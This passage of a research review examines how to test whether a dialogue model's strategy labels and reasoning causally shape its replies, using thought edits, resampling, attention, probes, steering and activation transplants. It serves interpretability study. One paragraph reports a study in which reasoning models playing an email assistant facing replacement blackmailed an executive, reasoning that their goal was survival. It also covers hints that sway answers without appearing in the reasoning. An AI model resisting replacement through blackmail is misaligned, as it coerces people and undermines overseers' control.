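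A model may also detect an edit and undo its effect. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) identifies three outcomes after an error in a model's reasoning: the model bypasses the error silently, corrects it openly, or carries it through to a wrong answer. A language-model judge found open corrections in 27% of the continuations. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) inserts errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 and checks the later reasoning and the final answer separately. A dialogue researcher could likewise check whether the rest of the thought returns to the original plan and, separately, whether the utterance does.

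How often a model repairs an error depends on the error and the text around it. Yee and colleagues added either 1 or 101 to a number in a worked maths solution, and all three models they tested repaired the larger error more often. Adding ten random typos earlier in the solution also led to more repairs. GPT-4 was most likely to repair an error when the correct number appeared earlier in the text, and least likely when the wrong number appeared twice.

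An edited thought should be fluent and consistent, with the new plan replacing the old one throughout. Edits to facts about the client are the easiest for a model to correct. If the edited thought says that the client's father died when it was her mother, the model can still get the correct fact from the conversation. A plan is a better target for editing because it usually appears only in the thought.

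Repairs are also harder to identify in dialogue than in maths. Suppose the researcher changes the plan to "I'll suggest a bereavement group" and the model reflects the client's sadness anyway. It may have ignored the new plan, or it may have rejected the plan because a suggestion would come too early. The new plan did not control the utterance in either case, but the original might still have had an effect, because a model can follow sensible plans and reject unsuitable ones. The researcher can test this by using a replacement that suits the moment as well as the original does, such as an open question about the client's mother.

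### Words copied from the edit

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* also traced words that appeared only in the inserted error. These words appeared more often in continuations that carried the error through than in those that bypassed it, which suggests that these models used the inserted text.

In dialogue, words that the reply copies from a new plan can mislead a classifier, just as words copied from a label can. The classifier may count "A bereavement group can feel like a lot when you miss her this much" as a suggestion, although it is closer to a reflection. Besides masking such words, the researcher can write a new plan that leaves out the reply's content, such as "I'll suggest something practical".

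### Resampling the thought

Edited thoughts, like forced labels, are often off-distribution. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, propose letting the model write the alternatives itself. Applied to a support model, their method would work like this:

1. The model writes a thought, and the researcher picks one sentence, such as "I'll reflect her sadness before I ask anything".
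2. She cuts the thought just before that sentence and has the model continue from there many times, each time finishing the thought and writing an utterance.
3. She separates the continuations whose first new sentence means the same as the original from those where it means something else. Macar and colleagues did this with an automatic measure of similarity.
4. She compares the strategies that the model delivered in the two groups.
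5. If the deleted plan comes back later in the thought, she cuts again at that point and resamples, and repeats this until the plan stays away.

The number of rounds in the last step is the sentence's "resilience". A simple deletion can hide a large effect if the model writes the plan again. Suppose the model reflects 98% of the time when the plan is in place. After the deletion, 60 continuations begin with something other than the plan, but the model returns to the plan later in 45 of them. It reflects in 44 of those 45 and in 5 of the other 15. The deletion seems to make little difference because the model still reflects in 82% of the 60 continuations, but the share is only 33% when the model doesn't return to the plan.

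Macar and colleagues found this kind of masking in a test of agents rather than dialogue. Four reasoning models played an email assistant that learns that a company is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. For each model, the researchers took 20 thoughts that led to blackmail and resampled 100 times from each sentence. When they ignored whether a replaced sentence's content came back later, all types of sentence seemed to matter about equally. When they kept only the continuations in which it never came back, sentences that laid out a plan had larger effects, while statements such as "My primary goal is survival" had almost none. Those statements also stopped coming back after only about one to four rounds of resampling.

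The 33% in the invented example mixes the effect of removing the plan with the effect of replacing it, though. In those 15 continuations, the model probably wrote a different plan, such as asking a question, which may be why it never returned to the first one. The comparison then measures the effect of having one plan rather than another, not of having a plan rather than none.

Macar and colleagues also compared resampled sentences with sentences from elsewhere. They inserted expressions of doubt, ethical concern and the like into the blackmail thoughts and looked at the text immediately around each insertion:

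| Source of the inserted sentence | No effect | Model acknowledged it but kept its plan | Model changed its plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the researchers | 24.5% | 10.7% | 64.7% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 9.7% | 64.2% |
| The same model in another context | 27.6% | 10.3% | 62.0% |
| Resampled in the same context | 11.4% | 21.1% | 67.4% |

The models ignored resampled sentences less than half as often as sentences from elsewhere, but changed their plans only slightly more often in response to them. The two kinds of sentence differed much more in their effect on final decisions. Sentences from elsewhere mostly left the rate of blackmail about the same, while resampled ones reduced it substantially, in some cases to zero.

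Macar and colleagues conclude that artificial edits can understate how much a thought matters. That seems right, but a model responds the same way to the same text whoever wrote it, so the resampled sentences must have differed from the artificial ones in content or wording. They probably fitted the situation better, and some may have contained the beginnings of another plan as well as the doubt.

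Artificial insertions sometimes work. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026), inserted statements of uncertainty, written as percentages, measurably steered four families of open-weight models away from faulty reasoning. The models were still poor at fixing the errors, with solve rates below 40% even when the error's location was known.

Resampling a thought has the same limits as sampling labels. If the model plans to reflect in all 200 continuations, the researcher can test another plan only by inserting it. When the plans do vary, the sentences that contain them may also differ in tone, length or detail.

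The final sentence of a thought can predict what the model does next while having little effect on it. Macar and colleagues had a model decide whether to interview job applicants, and after the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" it rejected the applicant 99% of the time. But the sentence had a minuscule effect, because the earlier reasoning had already settled the decision. A counsellor model's "So I'll reflect" could predict the next utterance just as well and have just as little effect. Replacing it with "So I'll ask a question" might still change the utterance completely, because replacement tests whether the model would follow a different sentence. Resampling measures how much the original sentence adds to what the model was already likely to do.

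The same researchers also moved thoughts between prompts, which can show how much of the context's influence passes through the thought. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and chose 40 cases in which the hint led it to that answer but its reasoning never mentioned the hint. Then they removed the hint, kept the first part of the reasoning, and let the model finish. The more of the reasoning they kept, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. This increase was usually gradual, with no jump at any one sentence.

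A researcher could add a supervisor's note that recommends reflections, let the model write its thought, and delete the note before the model speaks. If the model then reflects more often than it does with a thought written without the note, the thought has carried some of the note's influence. The influence may come through how the thought describes the client, even if the stated plan is the same in both cases.

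## Looking inside the model for the strategy's influence

Replacing a label or editing a thought can show that the text affects the utterance, but not whether the model had already selected a strategy before it wrote that text. Finding that out requires measurements inside the model. Researchers who have the model's weights can examine its internal state just before it writes the label, and trace the label's influence through the model as it writes the utterance.

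### Attention to the strategy's tokens

A language model passes information between tokens through "attention heads". As the model processes a token, each head gives a weight to that token and every earlier one. The weights add up to 1 and determine how much information the head takes from each token.

Madani, Saha and Srihari (2024), in *Steering Conversational Large Language Models for Long Emotional Support Conversations*, used these weights to study how well models follow a strategy. They had noticed that Llama models gave increasingly generic replies as a conversation went on, whatever strategy the prompt named. Suspecting that the models were giving the strategy less weight, they defined "strategy-relevant attention" (SRA):

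SRA = average of A(m, h, r, l) over all layers m, heads h, reply tokens r and strategy tokens l

A(m, h, r, l) is the weight that head h in layer m gives to token l of the strategy while the model processes token r of the reply.

They cut conversations from Liu and colleagues' collection at a random point between the 5th and 23rd turns, and told the model to continue with one of fifteen strategies. The standard prompt put the strategy and its definition in the system message, ahead of the whole conversation. Other prompts moved the older messages into the system message, before or after the strategy, and left only the last one, three or five outside it. Madani and colleagues also fine-tuned both models on replies that a larger Llama-2 had written under one of these prompts. A classifier then judged how often each version followed the strategy:

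| Version | Llama-2 7B: followed | Llama-2 7B: log SRA | Llama-3 8B: followed | Llama-3 8B: log SRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 14.4% | −7.294 | 59.4% | −6.916 |
| Last five messages outside, older ones before the strategy | 17.8% | −6.802 | 65.8% | −6.607 |
| Last three messages outside, older ones before the strategy | 29.4% | −6.394 | 71.1% | −6.337 |
| Last message outside, older ones before the strategy | 76.5% | −6.112 | 81.1% | −5.758 |
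| Fine-tuned, standard prompt | 93.3% | −6.126 | 94.0% | −5.760 |

Across the versions of each model, SRA correlated with the rate of following the strategy, at 0.94 for Llama-2 and 0.8 for Llama-3. Both models had trouble following the strategy as conversations got longer. The prompt with a single message outside kept Llama-2's attention and adherence fairly steady, and the fine-tuned model did even better at every depth.

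The last two rows of the table are a problem for SRA as a measure of influence. Fine-tuning raised adherence by 17 points for Llama-2 and 13 points for Llama-3 compared with the best of these prompts, but SRA hardly changed. So fine-tuning did not teach the models to give the strategy more weight than they already did with that prompt. The correlations also seem to rest on only eight versions of each model, which differ in many ways besides the position of the strategy.

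Any fall in SRA over a conversation is partly due to the growing number of tokens. The weights add up to 1, so doubling the number of earlier tokens halves the average weight per token. If the logarithms are natural, that alone would lower log SRA by 0.69, more than half the gap between Llama-2's standard and fine-tuned versions.

The adherence rates are also less certain than they look. Madani and colleagues trained their classifier on the same collection of replies that they used for fine-tuning, so the fine-tuned models may have picked up the cues that the classifier uses. To measure the classifier's accuracy, which was 93.6%, the researchers looked at the strategy it had predicted for each of 1,000 replies and then judged whether the reply used it. All 1,000 came from the fine-tuned models, so the classifier's accuracy on replies to the standard prompt is unknown.

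A simpler classifier, which uses only two- and three-word phrases, suggests what those cues might be. After removing common words, Madani and colleagues found that the phrases most typical of "collaborative planning" included "work together" and "brainstorm strategies". "Sounds like" marked reflective statements, "deep breathing" marked stress management, and "truly commendable" marked affirmation. All of these echo example sentences in the strategies' definitions, which were part of the prompt. In one reply, the fine-tuned Llama-3 offers to "come up with a plan that feels comfortable for you", which appears word for word in the definition of collaborative planning. A model that copies from a definition may well attend more to it, and the copied phrase helps the classifier recognise the strategy. Attention and measured adherence could then rise together even if the model had learned little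 about planning with a client.

Two of the researchers also compared 150 pairs of replies and scored which one followed the strategy better while staying natural and coherent. Their scores correlated with the difference in SRA at 0.80 and 0.82. This makes it less likely that the classifier created the whole relationship, but the pairs again came from different prompts or from the fine-tuned model. The strategy was also always an instruction in the prompt. To study a label the model wrote itself, a researcher would have to measure the weight that the utterance's tokens give to that label.

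### Why attention does not establish influence

Researchers had argued for several years before this study about whether attention counts as evidence. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested small models that classify texts or answer questions. They compared each word's attention weight with two other measures of its importance, one of which was how much the prediction changed when they removed the word, and often found that they didn't match. They also found very different sets of weights that led to nearly the same prediction, and concluded that attention weights largely don't explain predictions.

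Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the first result but objected to the second because Jain and Wallace had changed the weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce the changed weights. They also argued that the existence of other weights doesn't mean the original ones were arbitrary, since attention can be one explanation among several.

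Wiegreffe and Pinter also checked whether the models needed attention at all. On news classification, the F1 score was 0.964 with learned weights and 0.960 with equal weights on every word, so altering the weights could not have mattered much for that task. They then trained complete models to produce unusual weights, and tested those weights in a simpler classifier that processed each word without its neighbours. On film reviews, the ordinary weights gave an F1 score of 0.905, equal weights 0.863 and the unusual ones 0.700. The ordinary weights therefore contained information about which words matter. On one medical task, though, the unusual weights did as well as the ordinary ones (0.932 compared with 0.931).

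Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, altered the attention weights in trained text classifiers. They found that attention is a noisy predictor of importance, and that gradients often predict the effect of removing a weight better than the weight's size does.

All three studies used classifiers much simpler than a current dialogue model. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) reports a closer comparison, in which a language model was told not to use a certain word. Where most failures occurred, the model gave the forbidden word an average weight of 0.011 when it used the word and 0.012 when it avoided it. The weight on "Do not" was 0.006 in both cases. The weights therefore gave almost no indication of whether the instruction would work.

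A label's influence can also differ from its attention weight because of how attention works. An attention head multiplies each weight by a vector computed from the token, so a large weight on a vector close to zero contributes almost nothing. A label can also have a large effect while receiving little attention, because the model may store the label's content at the line break after it and then attend to the line break when generating the utterance. Forcing a different label detects that effect whether the information reaches the utterance directly or indirectly.

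### Decisions that researchers can read before the reasoning

Attention analysis covers what happens after the model writes the strategy label. To look for a decision made before the label, researchers train a "probe", a simple classifier that predicts the model's later behaviour from its activations, the lists of numbers it computes for each token at each layer.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, did this with five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The tasks were yes-or-no questions about anachronisms, logic, socially acceptable behaviour and sports, so none involved dialogue. The prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the researchers recorded the activations at that final colon, before the model had written any reasoning. Using 500 training questions per task, they averaged the activations that came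 before each answer and took the difference:

w = average before "yes" − average before "no"

For new questions, they measured how closely the activations pointed in the direction w. The AUC in the table below is the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" case scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" case, so 0.5 is guessing. The researchers also replaced the written reasoning with an ellipsis, or with similar reasoning that implied the opposite answer. The ranges cover the five models:

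| Task | AUC before the reasoning | Answers changed by removing the reasoning | Answers changed by misleading reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Logic | 0.688–0.878 | 0–20% | 18–40% |
| Social behaviour | 0.993–0.998 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sports | 0.808–0.961 | 10–52% | 16–54% |

The first row is the most relevant to stated strategies. The probe could predict a model's answer about anachronisms almost perfectly in advance, and the model rarely needed its reasoning to reach that answer. Yet misleading reasoning changed the answer more than half the time. A model can therefore settle on an answer early and still be strongly affected by the text. Similarly, a counsellor model might settle on "reflect" before it writes a strategy label, but still ask a question if the label is forced to be "question".

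*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) points out that a probe can find information in the activations whether or not the model uses it. Cox and colleagues therefore tried "steering", adding a multiple of w to the activations at every token after the prompt and checking whether the answer flipped. As a control, they added random vectors of the same length at right angles to w. Steering along w always flipped more answers than the random vectors did, especially in the larger models. But the random vectors also flipped many answers, often approaching the 50% expected from random guessing.

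The reasoning after a successful flip often changed to suit the new answer. One steered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, which made a sentence about him playing basketball seem plausible. Other models stated correct facts and then drew the opposite conclusion. Cox and colleagues argue that such tailored mistakes show intact reasoning. But they also re-checked a sample of 200 flipped answers, and a language-model judge had originally marked 108 of these as having both false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow, so many flips may have come from general damage. Steering also continued while the model wrote its final answer, so it could have pushed the answer directly without changing any earlier decision. In GPT-OSS 20B, a model trained to reason at length, steering worked hardly any better than random vectors.

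Tool use is closer to choosing a counselling strategy, since Baldo and colleagues had models select therapeutic moves through tool calls. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) predicted, before two reasoning models wrote any reasoning, whether they would call a tool. The AUC was above 0.9 on both benchmarks. Steering at the highest strength flipped between 11% and 79% of decisions when the models reasoned first, while a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped none. In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" and the model's only tool was a volume control. The model normally explained that it couldn't play music, but with steering it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100.

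Some of that predictability may come from the request rather than from the model's decision. The benchmarks include cases with no suitable tool, and some of these list no tools at all. A probe that only detected a missing tool would predict many of the model's choices.

### Testing for an early decision in dialogue

None of these studies probed a dialogue model for its next strategy, but a researcher could adapt the method:

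1. She collects several thousand contexts and records the activations at the last token before the label.
2. The model writes its own label and utterance in each context, and a classifier that can't see the label identifies the delivered strategy.
3. She trains a probe to predict that strategy from the activations, using some of the contexts.
4. In the remaining contexts, she forces a label that differs from the probe's prediction, as in a forced-label table, and also one that matches it.

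*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) describes a related steering procedure. It uses a probe to predict whether a task needs a tool, then starts the model's response with a matching sentence, such as "I need to use a tool for this question." The model can still act against that sentence. For the dialogue test, the researcher would instead insert a sentence that contradicts the probe's prediction.

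These invented results show how she could combine the two measurements:

| Probe's prediction | Reflections after forced "reflection" | Reflections after forced "question" | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident: reflection | 95% | 90% | The model had settled on reflecting, and the label has little effect |
| Confident: reflection | 95% | 10% | The model leaned towards reflecting, but the label can override it |
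| Uncertain | 90% | 10% | The choice of label largely settles what the model does |

The probe can only predict the mix of strategies in each context. If the model uses reflection in 70% of samples from one context, no probe can predict the strategy of individual samples with more than 70% accuracy, because every sample starts from the same activations. Low probe accuracy is also poor evidence that the model hasn't selected a strategy, since the activations may encode the selection in a form that a simple classifier can't detect.

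A probe that predicts the strategy accurately may only be detecting the topic. If clients who mention a death nearly always receive reflections, a probe that detects bereavement will predict reflections without detecting the model's choice of strategy. The researcher can train an ordinary text classifier on the same conversations and see whether the probe does better. She can also follow *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026), which trains one probe for whether a task needs a tool and another for whether the model calls one. In dialogue, one probe would predict which strategy experts recommend and the other which strategy the model delivers. The most informative contexts would be those where the two strategies differ, such as when a client is grieving and the model habitually gives advice.

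Steering can then test whether the model's state before the label affects the delivered strategy. The researcher adds the probe's direction only to tokens before the label, and forces the same label in the steered and unsteered runs. If the delivered strategy still changes, the earlier state has an influence that doesn't depend on which label the model writes. Steering stops before the label so that it doesn't directly push the final words.

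### Transplanting internal states

A researcher can also copy activations from one run of the model into another, which tests states the model itself produced. *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im, Oldfield and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to study how a hint affects a model's reasoning. Two models read posts about moral conflicts and judged whether the writer was in the wrong. In half of the prompts, the user said they thought the writer was. This suggestion lowered accuracy from 72.3% to 62.5% for a DeepSeek model and from 76.2% to 72.6% for Gemma 4. A keyword search followed by manual checks found that DeepSeek's reasoning mentioned the suggestion in 113 of 500 responses, and Gemma's in only 4.

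Im and colleagues kept one response fixed and ran it through the model under both prompts. At each position, they compared the model's probabilities for the next token, so differences between sampled texts couldn't hide the suggestion's effect. They then trained a small network to edit the activations halfway through the model. Its aim was to make the next-token probabilities under one prompt match those under the other. They measured success as

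recovery = 1 − (KL divergence after the edit / KL divergence before it)

A recovery of 100% would mean the edit fully reproduced the effect of adding or removing the suggestion. The trained network reached 47.8% for DeepSeek. When Im and colleagues instead trained it to reproduce the other run's activations, recovery was 20.4%, and for Gemma it could be negative. Internal states that look similar overall can evidently lead to different behaviour.

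The trained edits might work through a mechanism that the model itself doesn't use, so Im and colleagues used them only to find promising positions, then copied the model's own activations between the two runs at those positions. The important positions were the final question in the prompt and "filler" tokens in the response, such as indentation, line breaks and punctuation. Copying both sets recovered 16.2% of the effect for Gemma and 19.3% for DeepSeek, while copying the same number of random tokens recovered much less. Most of the effect remains unexplained, and the study covers only one kind of suggestion. But the result for filler tokens is a reason to distrust SRA, which ignores any influence that reaches the reply through tokens outside the strategy.

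In dialogue, a researcher could run the model twice on the same conversation and utterance, once with the label "reflection" and once with "question", and copy activations from one run into the other. Copying every layer's activations at the label's tokens would only repeat the label swap, because the label affects the utterance only through those activations. Copying activations from a single layer, or only at the line break after the label, would show which layers and positions carry the label's influence.

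To test whether the model chooses a strategy before it writes the label, a researcher can use two versions of a conversation, one that usually leads the model to reflect and another that usually leads it to ask. She forces the same label in both, then copies the activations at the last token before the label from the asking version into the reflecting version. If the model then reflects less often and asks more, the copied activations affected the strategy independently of the label. They may also carry over other details of the asking version, so she should classify the strategy of newly sampled utterances as well as compare token probabilities.

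### Damaged replies and closed models

Strong steering can damage the text. In Cox and colleagues' study, more responses lacked a readable answer as the steering strength increased. *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) steered a small reasoning model to skip unnecessary checks in maths problems. At full strength, the model switched into Chinese in 37% of its attempts at hard problems. Predicting a behaviour well also didn't guarantee control over it. A probe predicted fairly well when a useful check was about to begin (AUC 0.84), but two attempts to steer selectively failed to improve the balance between accuracy and length.

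Steering can damage a counselling reply, and the damage may be harder to spot than a missing answer. If steering away from reflection makes the reply vague and repetitive, a classifier will count fewer reflections even though the model hasn't chosen another strategy. The researcher should use the weakest steering that has an effect, compare it with steering in random directions, and check that the replies are still fluent. She should also check that steering produces the intended strategy, since damage alone could remove the original one.

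All of these methods require access to the model's activations, which outside researchers don't have for closed models such as GPT and Claude. They could run the tests on an open model with the same prompts, but that model might reach its decisions differently. Yang and colleagues' system is easier to study because its thoughts also work when Llama-3 70B replaces GPT-4o. Outsiders can still force labels or edit thoughts in a closed model if the interface lets them write the start of its response, but they can't check whether the model had already settled on a strategy.
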